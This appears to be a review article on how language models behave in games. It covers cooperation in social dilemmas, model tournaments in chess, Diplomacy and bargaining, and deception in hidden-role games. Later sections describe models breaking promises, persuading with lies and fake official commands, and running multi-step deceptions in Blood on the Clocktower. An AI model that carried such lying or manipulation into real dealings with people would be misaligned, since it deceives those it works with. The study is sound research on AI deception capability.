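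*Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models in Chinese dialogues of 12 to 76 turns. In one dialogue, a user mentions a cat and more than 40 turns later asks for flowers for the home. The model must remember the cat and leave out lilies, which are toxic to cats.

Other tasks require a model to hold back. In one, a user sets strict conditions for quarantining a batch of medicine, reports several worrying signs that do not meet them, and then asks for the quarantine plan. The correct response is to withhold the plan until one of the conditions is met. GPT-5.5 did best overall, but it met every requirement in only 41.1% of its responses across all the tasks. However, the researchers had selected the tasks partly for their difficulty.

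## Cooperation and defection in repeated games

A buyer who pushes too hard can lose the sale, so the buyer's self-interest gives the seller some protection. Social dilemmas lack that protection, because each player earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, even though everyone earns less if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. In 2025 experiments, reasoning models refused to cooperate far more often than models that answer directly, but later experiments complicate the simple conclusion that reasoning makes models selfish.

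### One round of a public goods game

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a public goods game with four players. Each starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all into a shared pot. The game doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, including anyone who put in nothing.

| Other players who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from keeping |
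|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 250 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |

A contribution of 100 points becomes 200, but the contributor gets only 50 back, and the other three players share 150. A free-rider, who keeps the points and still takes a share of the pot, therefore always ends up with 50 more than by contributing, while the others get 150 less in total. In the equilibrium of a single round, nobody contributes, and everyone ends with 100 points instead of the 200 they would have if everyone contributed.

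The prisoner's dilemma is the two-player version. In Li and Shirado's form, each player starts with 100 points and can give them to the other, who receives double. If both give, each ends with 200 points, and if both keep, each ends with 100. If only one gives, that player ends with nothing and the other has 300.

### o1 against GPT-4o

Li and Shirado ran each model 100 times in each game, with these rates of cooperation:

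| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off / on | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the gap varies widely. Only the Claude row compares one model with its reasoning switched off and on, and its cooperation fell by 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. The other rows compare separately released models, so the large gaps may come from differences in training. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without a long chain of thought.

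Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o itself to reason through a set number of steps. Its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps, and most of the drop came within the first five or six. This is better evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation, because the model's weights stay the same. However, GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". Asking the model to reflect and answer again had a similar effect, though such a request may imply that the first answer was wrong.

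The prompts described the payoffs but did not give the models a goal. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of 100 points to give to the other. A purely self-interested player would give nothing, but o1 did so in only 16% of trials. It gave 42 points on average, compared with about 50 for GPT-4o.

### Who pays to punish?

Groups can discourage free-riding by punishing it, though the punisher usually has to give something up. Li and Shirado tested this in three games. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers the model a share of 100 points, and the model can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the other two, the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who failed to return its generosity, or from someone who took points from a third player.

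o1 punished less than GPT-4o in all three, most clearly on behalf of the third player (59% against 98%), although the ultimatum difference could be chance. Gemini's reasoning model also punished less. The DeepSeek and Claude results were mixed, with reasoning lowering punishment by the injured player but raising it in the other two games. DeepSeek-R1 demanded at least 22 points in the ultimatum game, on average, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 10. R1 also punished the taker in all 100 trials.

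In a single round, a player who punishes only loses points, so a purely selfish player would never punish and would accept any positive offer. Yet the model that never cooperated in either dilemma gave up points to punish unfairness, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning had simply made it selfish.

### Mixed groups

Li and Shirado then put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. Each contribution added 100 points to the group's total, so a group could gain at most 4,000 points. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740.

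In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%. GPT-4o's rate then fell by more than o1's rose, and the group's overall rate ended below 50%. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. Adding more o1 players lowered the group's earnings, so o1's advantage depended on having partners who contributed.

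These games were repeated only in a limited sense. The researchers deliberately did not announce that there would be further rounds, and each new prompt reported only the previous round. o1 had little reason to expect that contributing now would lead others to contribute later, which is the usual argument for cooperating in a repeated game.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave models a longer game and a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every player chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and shared them within the group. Members of the sanctioning group had 20 more tokens, and could spend one to give another member one token or take three away.

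If all seven are in one group, a player who contributes 20 tokens gets back about 4.6 of them, so free-riding saves 15.4. If each of the other six spends one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18. Modest punishment is enough to make contributing the better choice, but each member keeps more tokens by leaving the punishment to somebody else.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Chose the sanctioning group |
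|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% |

The four models without long reasoning all contributed more than any of the reasoning models. In the human experiment that inspired the design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and nearly all ended up in the sanctioning group. People mostly punished, whereas every model gave more rewards than punishments.

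The three o3-mini rows are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. Average contributions rose with reasoning effort, but earnings fell from 43.7 tokens a round at low effort to 37.0 at high effort. Punishment also became more common relative to rewards, which may explain the lower earnings because punishment destroys tokens. This is weak evidence, with only one run at high effort, but it doesn't support the idea that more reasoning always means lower contributions.

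### Selfishness, calculation or wording

The 2025 results have several possible explanations. Reasoning may make a model put its own points first even when the prompt gives it reasons to pursue other goals. It may also lead the model to treat the prompt as a game theory problem and work out the equilibrium of the game as described. The model would then defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and cooperate where cooperation earns it more points. A third possibility is that the wording of the prompt largely determines the outcome, with or without reasoning.

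A selfish player who calculates well will also cooperate when doing so raises their own payoff, so the first two explanations often predict the same move. They differ over where the goal comes from. Experimenters can separate them by changing the incentives but not the goal, or the wording but not the incentives.

### Changing the incentives

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. In single rounds, the recent models nearly always defected. Gemini 3 Flash did so both with medium reasoning and when told to answer without reasoning, and so did the instruction-tuned Qwen3-30B, a non-reasoning model. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games. Given the instruction to maximise its own points, that looks more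 like poor play than generosity. In some cases GPT-4o recognised the best move and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

The researchers then added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile. One was repetition with the same partner, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the victim gets 0. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects forever after. If δ is the chance of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

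$$\frac{2}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 3+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\ge\tfrac12$$

At δ = 0.8, cooperation is worth 10 points and defection 7. The same wish for points that recommends defecting once now recommends cooperating.

A contract can achieve this in a single round. If a defector must give the other player 1.5 points, a lone defector ends with 1.5 points instead of 3, which is less than the 2 from cooperating. A player can instead delegate the decision to a mediator that cooperates if both players delegate and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating then carries no risk of exploitation. The models had to write the contracts and mediators themselves and vote on them. In the reputation versions, players met a new partner each round and could see that partner's record.

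Tewolde and colleagues scored each mechanism from 0, if everyone defects, to 1, if everyone cooperates. They also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more:

| Mechanism | Six models equally common | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not calculated |
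| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Models that defect in every single-round game can evidently cooperate when cooperation earns them more, as the calculation explanation predicts. Reasoning during play again made little difference. Under repetition, Gemini 3 Flash earned 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without; under mediation, it earned 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without. Each match-up was run only three times, which is too few to detect small differences.

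The reputation results are harder to explain as strategic calculation. Models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds became less likely, although a shorter future gives a player less reason to protect a reputation. The models seem to handle a direct exchange of favours much better than a record of how strangers treated each other.

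### The same dilemma as a story

The strongest evidence about wording comes from Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They wrote 1,535 short scenarios about AI risks, each with the structure of a simple two-player game, and had 15 models choose for both sides separately. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. The researchers then showed models the same games as bare payoffs, with moves labelled "Action A" and "Action B". This is how often both sides cooperated in the 490 prisoner's dilemmas:

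| Model | Story | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.5 went from almost total cooperation to none when the wording changed, with the same payoffs and reasoning setting. If reasoning had made the model selfish, it should have defected in the stories too. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which do not produce long reasoning traces, also shifted sharply, so sensitivity to wording is not unique to reasoning models. But wording cannot be the whole explanation, because the models responded so differently to the same stories.

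Defection in the stories often harms patients, voters or the public, so a model may cooperate to protect them rather than the other player. Cobben and colleagues also tried adding the numbers while keeping the stories intact. This lowered the rate of socially best outcomes by an average of 10.6 points across the prisoner's dilemma and a game called Chicken, much less than removing the story did in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed. The human stakes therefore seem to matter more than the absence of numbers.

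Some of the behaviour in the stories still looks like calculation. In Chicken, each player can swerve or drive straight, and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. If the other player will certainly swerve, the best reply is to go straight. When Cobben and colleagues added a line telling models that the other side had promised to swerve, crashes rose from 6% to 26%, and when the promise was replaced with a binding contract, they rose to 38%. Both players had received the same assurance, and both often took advantage of it by going straight.

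### Twenty rounds and a harmless game

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations of models over 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The older group was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the newer was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, all with reasoning. Their opponents followed fixed programs. A generous program rewarded cooperation and forgave some defections, while an extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep its victim cooperating. Models also learned the opponent's supposed reputation and saw a picture of its facial expression after each round.

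Overall, the newer models cooperated in 52% to 57% of rounds, no less than the older ones, which cooperated in 43% to 57%. The newer models cooperated 91% of the time with generous opponent programs and 18% with extortionate ones. Their choices mostly matched simple rules, such as always cooperating with the generous program and copying the extortionate one's last move. Facial expressions changed what the models expected the opponent to do but had no clear overall effect on their own choices.

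A player can defect in the last round without facing retaliation, because no rounds follow. With generous opponents, GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all 90 games, often while predicting that the opponent would cooperate. This earned it more points, since defecting is worth 7 and cooperating is worth 5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90, which shows that a reasoning model need not take such a gain, though it is hard to tell from the choice alone whether it overlooked the chance or declined it. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated more often when the opponent had a good reputation.

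The researchers also used a harmony game, in which cooperation is best for everyone. Cooperating earns 8 points if the other player cooperates and 7 if they defect, while defecting earns 7 and 3 respectively. The older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and often copied a defecting opponent, even though this lowered their own score. The newer models cooperated in every round, so their defection in other games does not come from a general reluctance to cooperate.

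With thinking effort at its minimum, the newer models still made the best choice in every round but one, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 defected after four defections by its opponent to try to change the opponent's behaviour. Since so little reasoning was enough, much of the improvement probably came from training rather than from deliberation during the game. Reasoning training may be part of that, but the two generations also differ in size, data and safety training. None of the six open-weight models that de Melo and colleagues tested cooperated fully in the harmony game, though some were reasoning models.

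### Does the pattern hold in newer models?

The sharp divide in 2025 between models with and without reasoning has faded, partly because newer models without reasoning now defect too. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that switching reasoning off no longer restores the older, more cooperative behaviour because developers train nearly all recent models on text from reasoning models. If they are right, comparing a current model with reasoning on and off will understate the effect of reasoning training.

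Calculation explains the newer models' behaviour well in a single dilemma stated in points. In a realistic story, the particular model matters more than whether it reasons, since Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast are both reasoning models but behave differently. Anyone deploying a model as an agent would learn more by testing it in the intended setting than from its score on an abstract prisoner's dilemma.

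The newest models in these experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, are already behind the leading models of late 2026. De Melo and colleagues call for a test that varies how much a single model reasons. This test would be most useful in a long game against opponents that adapt, because the opponents in their experiments never changed strategy, no matter how the models treated them.

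## Tournaments between models

The programs that de Melo and colleagues used as opponents never responded to a new tactic with one of their own. Other models can, and a tournament lets researchers compare many of them at once. Early results were poor. No model matched human players on GameBench, a 2024 suite, and GPT-4 sometimes did worse than choosing moves at random, according to *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2026) by Duffy, Paech and colleagues.

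### Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a knockout chess tournament for eight models. The models played through text alone, without chess software, and could attempt illegal moves. OpenAI's o3 won. Chessdom lists o3's estimated rating on the human scale as 1686, the level of a decent club player, and the runner-up Grok 4's as 1395. By the Elo formula, o3 would score about 84% against Grok 4. Because a knockout can eliminate a strong model after one bad match, the organisers based the lasting ranking on at least 40 games between every pair of models.

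In February 2026, Game Arena updated its chess ranking and added Werewolf and poker. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. Google makes both models and helps run the platform, though the game software is public. Google has since released Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4, so these standings are already old.

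Each game has its own scoring. Chess uses Elo ratings, and Werewolf uses an equilibrium rating, listed beside the average cost of a game. A single rating can't show whether a model is better at detecting lies as a villager or telling them as a werewolf. In poker, two models play no-limit Texas hold'em, where a player can bet all their chips at any time. In the combined ranking, winning a match by one chip counts as much as winning by thousands.

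The combined ranking of November 2026 covers ten games and leaves out Werewolf. Plomecka and colleagues give each game equal weight, regardless of how many matches it has. In the two team games, a model's partner is a copy of itself, so a high score does not show that the model could work with a different partner.

Chess shows most clearly how far language models remain behind specialist programs. At the 2025 launch, Google wrote in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* that engines such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model. ChessBenchLLM, an independent ranking, estimates ratings partly from games against engines. Its highest-rated language model is Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, which is rated 2243 on the Lichess scale at medium reasoning effort. That is the level of a strong amateur, but the estimate comes from only 13 games, and the true rating could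 plausibly be anywhere from 2038 to 2449. The best engines are rated above 3,000 on their own lists. The scales differ, but on a single scale, a player rated 1,000 points lower can expect about one draw in 160 games and no wins.

ChessBenchLLM also lists Gemini 4 Carbon at low effort (2150) and high effort (2101), but these figures come from too few games to show whether more reasoning helps.

Researchers have already solved two other Game Arena games, Four in a Row and checkers, so they could measure exactly how far a model's play is from perfect. With perfect play, the first player wins Four in a Row, and checkers ends in a draw. A model that moves first in Four in a Row and fails to win has therefore made a mistake. The ratings don't count such mistakes because they only compare models with one another.

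### Cattle Trade

*CATTLE TRADE* (Müller and Müller, May 2026) tested models on a card game that, unlike chess, has hidden cards, money and deals. Four players collect animal cards. There are ten kinds of animal, with four cards of each, and only complete sets count. A player's final score is the total value of their sets multiplied by the number of sets, so three lower-value sets can beat the two most valuable ones. For example, pig (650), goat (350) and sheep (250) score 1,250 × 3 = 3,750, while horse (1,000) and cow (800) score 1,800 × 2 = 3,600.

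On each turn, a player either auctions a new card or challenges another player for an animal that both of them hold. The auctioneer can sell to the highest bidder, or pay that bidder the amount of the bid and keep the card. In a challenge, the attacker offers a pile of money cards face down. The opponent can take the pile unseen and hand over the animal, or make a hidden counter-offer. If there is a counter-offer, the larger sum wins. Some money cards are worth zero, so the attacker can bluff with a pile of them. A counter-offer of 10 coins beats such a bluff.

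Seven inexpensive models and three simple programs played 242 games. Tracker, one of the programs, counts cards and estimates how much money everyone has. SetRace bids aggressively for cards that bring it closer to a complete set, and Economy limits its spending. This table covers 98 of the games:

| Player | TrueSkill rating | Points per coin spent | Challenges that were pure bluffs | Bids that raised its own standing bid |
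|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 9% | 22% |
| Tracker (program) | 28.7 | 1.55 | 27% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 7% | 7% |
| SetRace (program) | 27.3 | 1.46 | 23% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 16% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 17% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 15% | 75% |
| Economy (program) | 22.1 | 0.78 | 31% | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 16% | 9% |
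| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 26% | 79% |

Tracker finished ahead of six of the seven models and SetRace ahead of five, although Tracker's lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is well within the margin of error. In 172 of the 242 games, one model faced three programs, so a model as strong as the programs would win a quarter of the time. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% of its games and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 won between 7% and 14%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite lost all 28. The models received the same public information that Tracker used but had to extract it from text, while Tracker received exact numbers.

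Bad spending hurt the weaker models most. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite typically bid about twice the value of a whole set for a single card, both early and late in the game. Gemini 3 Flash bid about a quarter of a set's value early on and 2.5 times the set's value late in the game, when one more card could complete a set and raise the multiplier. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite also challenged for a goose after running out of money, when any counter-offer would beat it.

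Other habits that Müller and Müller criticise explain less of the results. The programs never bid more than they had, but even the worst model overbid in only 1.2% of auctions. DeepSeek-V3.2 once raised its own bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. Yet Tracker and SetRace also raised their own bids often and did well, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely raised its own and came ninth out of ten. Frequent bluffing wasn't a clear mistake either. The choice of target seems to matter more, and Gemini 3 Flash bluffed against opponents who had no money for a counter-offer.

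All the models ran at low reasoning effort. The two best models were Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote about 1,500 tokens per call, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which wrote about 80. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the most.

### Diplomacy with messages

In Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of pre-First World War Europe, and a player wins by holding 18 of the 34 supply centres. Players negotiate, then all move at once. DORA played without messages, and earlier programs that could negotiate needed special training for the game.

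Duffy and colleagues built a harness that lets an ordinary model play the full game without such training. It turns the map into text and lists, for each unit, the neighbouring territories, the nearest enemies and the nearest supply centres. The prompt also includes every legal order, a private diary and the model's view of each other player, on a scale from ally to enemy. If a model gives an invalid order, the software prompts it again and, if that fails, makes the unit hold its position. With this help, even models with 24 billion parameters could finish a game.

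Each model in the main test played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. The score counts years survived and supply centres held, with a bonus for winning early. Larger models generally scored higher, though the margins of error overlap and the size groups are rough. Kimi-K2, for instance, is classed as medium despite having about a trillion parameters.

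The two best models were o3 and Kimi-K2, which answers without a long chain of thought. o3's lead was 3.1 points without messages but only 0.65 points with them, and the smaller lead could easily be chance. o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even as its army grew, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

Prompts made a large difference. Small models tended to hold their units in place, but when the researchers rewrote the prompt to demand attacks, the share of hold orders from Mistral-Small fell from 59% to 24%. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the original prompt and 9 of 10 with the new one.

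Duffy and colleagues tested persuasion in a position where every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey had one round of messages to change this, using a prescribed method, and succeeded if another player stopped rating it an enemy. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness, and messages containing a fake official command also worked. But Mistral-Small played all the targets, so the results may reflect that model's behavior more than persuasion between models in general.

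The researchers scored betrayal with two GPT-4o judges. The first picked out France's promises, and the second checked them against France's next orders. Over eight games per model, Kimi-K2 broke 51% of its promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash 35%. Little of this gap comes from the kinds of promises each model made. Kimi-K2 promised joint attacks more often, and all four models the researchers tracked broke most of those promises, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash's mix of promises Kimi-K2 would still have broken about 48%.

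Some of these betrayals were probably mistakes. The second judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of orders as invalid. Models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, and support orders were a common source of errors. Duffy and colleagues checked the labels by comparing GPT-4o's output at three settings, which would not reveal an error that occurred at all three.

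### Five models haggling

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a bargaining tournament at Yale. Each of five models played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 products, for 15,000 negotiations in total. The buyer's maximum price was above the seller's minimum for 400 of the products, while no price could satisfy both sides for the other 200. The models made binding offers through fixed commands and sent messages separately, so software could score every deal without a judge.

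This is the average share of the surplus on the 400 products where a deal was possible, with failed negotiations counted as zero:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers usually got more than buyers, probably because they named the first price. o3 used this advantage most, opening at 3.04 times its limit on average as a seller, while the others opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up about 55% of the remaining distance to its limit each round. The bicycle seller, with a limit of $30, would open at $91, then drop to about $58 and then $42, which the buyer could afford.

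Despite its high opening price, o3 had the highest deal rate in both roles, at 98% as buyer and 96% as seller. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals (86%) and got the worst prices. All five models had instructions to open aggressively and make smaller and smaller concessions, so the tournament partly measures how well they followed those instructions.

o3 also pushed weaker sellers into losses. On the products where no good deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 was the seller, it never did.

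A larger competition gave a different impression of hard bargaining. Entrants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then played over 180,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan, warmth helped, and aggression risked a breakdown in talks. The Yale results may appear newer than they are, because Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) presented them as news in December, although all five models date from 2025.

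### Thirteen models against one simulator

A model may do well in a tournament because its opponents are weak. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem with TERMS-Bench, in which 13 models bargain with the same simulated buyer or seller. Formulas with some randomness determine the simulator's offers, and a language model only puts them into words. Each model played 1,800 negotiations at the highest reasoning effort it supported.

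Twelve of the models closed at least 95% of the possible deals, but their average share of the surplus ranged from 52% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro to 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers also tested three programs that gave up a fixed fraction of the distance to their limit with each offer, and the best of these got 39%. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest model in the test, did worse than the programs, with 19%.

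All 13 models did 1 to 6 percentage points worse when the simulator's messages contained useful hints about its attitude. Friendly messages led models to concede too much. The models also had to report their beliefs about the other side, and the leading models' beliefs did not become more accurate over ten rounds.

Zhang and colleagues then gave some models extra information. Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the simulator's hidden limit, urgency and attitude closed only 1% of the gap between it and a reference player that the researchers had computed. Giving it the actual values closed the whole gap. This fits the prediction that reasoning cannot replace a missing fact. GPT-4o-mini had a different problem, since 98% of its gap remained even with the actual values.

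### What carries over between games

Some general strength carries over between games. o3 came first in the 2025 chess event, the Diplomacy test and the Yale tournament, and Gemini 3 Flash did well in chess, Werewolf and Cattle Trade. Finer rankings vary much more. In TERMS-Bench, Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and GPT-5.5 came seventh. In Zhu and colleagues' business-school negotiations, Claude Opus 4.5 came first in one kind of bargaining and eleventh in another.

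None of these rankings isolates the effect of reasoning training, because the models also differ in other ways. o3 and GPT-4.1 come from the same company, but o3's lead in haggling could come from reinforcement learning, from the tokens it writes before each offer, or from differences in size and data. The top two models in the haggling tournament both reason at length, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason before it answers, was the worst buyer.

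Differences in reasoning effort also make results harder to compare. On a general index of model ability, GPT-5.4 Nano scores 44 at its highest effort, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scores 34. But GPT-5.4 Nano finished far behind Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in Cattle Trade, where both ran at low effort. The game may require different skills, or GPT-5.4 Nano may perform worse without longer reasoning.

The results also differ on how much instructions matter. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), Claude agents traded books for the company's employees. Anthropic re-ran the market dozens of times with other models and instructions, and the choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. Yet a new prompt tripled Devstral-Small's wins at Diplomacy. A small model with an obvious weakness, such as leaving its armies where they are, probably benefits more from good instructions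 than a model that already trades well.

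## How well models lie and detect lies

A single Werewolf rating, like the one in Game Arena, combines skill at lying with skill at detecting lies. To separate them, researchers have to score each role, or each statement, on its own.

### Hidden roles

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly form a team and know their teammates, while everyone else knows only their own role. The minority usually kills one player each night, and by day the survivors talk and vote on whom to remove. Minority players have to pass as ordinary ones, so they can hardly win without misleading people, and the majority wins by working out whom to believe. A model's record in the minority therefore reflects how well it lies, and its record in the majority how well it detects lies.

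The rules of a game also affect a model's record at lying and at detecting lies. Suppose two werewolves and six other players play Werewolf without special roles, and the players exile someone at random each day. The village gets at most three votes, with seven, five and three players alive, and must exile both werewolves to win, which happens in 23% of games. The werewolves win the other 77% without persuading anyone, so a werewolf win rate of 70% would not be evidence of skill at lying. Win rates also depend on the opponents, because even a clumsy liar can beat players who believe everything.

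### Blood on the Clocktower

The largest recent test uses Blood on the Clocktower, a game similar to Werewolf but more complex. For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 running models against each other and ranked them on 386 games. The evil players know each other, and their leader, the Demon, kills a player each night. The good team wins by executing the Demon. Each player has a role with a special power. Many good roles provide clues, but evil powers and the game's rules can make a clue false.

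In every game, copies of one model played the entire good team and copies of another played the entire evil team. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, ranked first, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released that February. A gap that size means GPT-6 Astra should win about 92% of games between the two.

That comparison mixes seven months of progress with the differences between two companies. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, compares two OpenAI models on the same ranking. GPT-6 Astra was 580 points ahead of GPT-5.4, which was released in March. By these figures, GPT-5.4 would have won about 30% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6. Patel attributes the improvement to better coordination, strategic reasoning and coherence over long games. As in Game Arena's team games, though, a model's teammates were always copies of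 itself.

### How one deception worked

In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon, Harper, claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that gets a clue about who is evil. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power works even after the Baron dies. In a private message, Alex suggested that Harper accuse Alex. Alex explained that if the good team had an Undertaker, who learns the role of each executed player, the Undertaker's report would make Harper look honest.

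Harper made the accusation, and the good players executed Alex. The real Undertaker then announced that Alex had been the Baron and concluded that Harper's clue was genuine. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing good players at night until the evil team won.

The Undertaker's report was true, but the good team inferred too much from it. Suppose that before the report the players thought Harper equally likely to be an honest Investigator or a bluffing Demon, and that an honest Investigator's accusation is always right. If a bluffing Demon would betray a teammate one time in ten, the report raises the chance that Harper is honest to 91%. If the Demon would do so half the time, the chance rises only to 67%. How much the players should trust Harper depends on how often opponents use this trick, just as the right reply to a bet in Kuhn poker depends on how often the opponent bluffs.

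In another game, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6, and the good players had correctly identified the Demon. One good player was the Saint, whose execution makes the good team lose. An evil player who would inherit the Demon's role joined the calls to execute the Demon. This player proposed that if the game continued after the execution, the town should execute the Saint next, arguing that the Saint must have been lying. The Saint agreed, expecting the Demon's execution to end the game.

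Patel picked these games because they were impressive, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. He also reports that the games exposed limits in long-term strategy and reasoning. According to Blanco, when playing on the good side, Anthropic's models are easier to deceive than OpenAI's, which are more sceptical of an isolated piece of evidence. The case of the Baron fits that description. The project has published 538 games with every player's reasoning, so readers can count such mistakes themselves.

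A werewolf had already sacrificed a teammate in a 2025 tournament between seven models, which GPT-5 won. According to The Decoder, the researchers also observed that OpenAI's o3 adapted well to new information, while o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, argued well on individual points but struggled to adjust as the game changed. Both models reason at length before speaking, so long reasoning alone was not enough to play well.

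### Scoring each statement

Win rates cannot show which lies worked, so *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scored Werewolf statement by statement. Each game had four villagers, two werewolves, a seer who could check one player's role each night, and a doctor who could protect one player. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players recorded whether they thought it was. Deception included leaving things out and changing the subject, as well as making things up.

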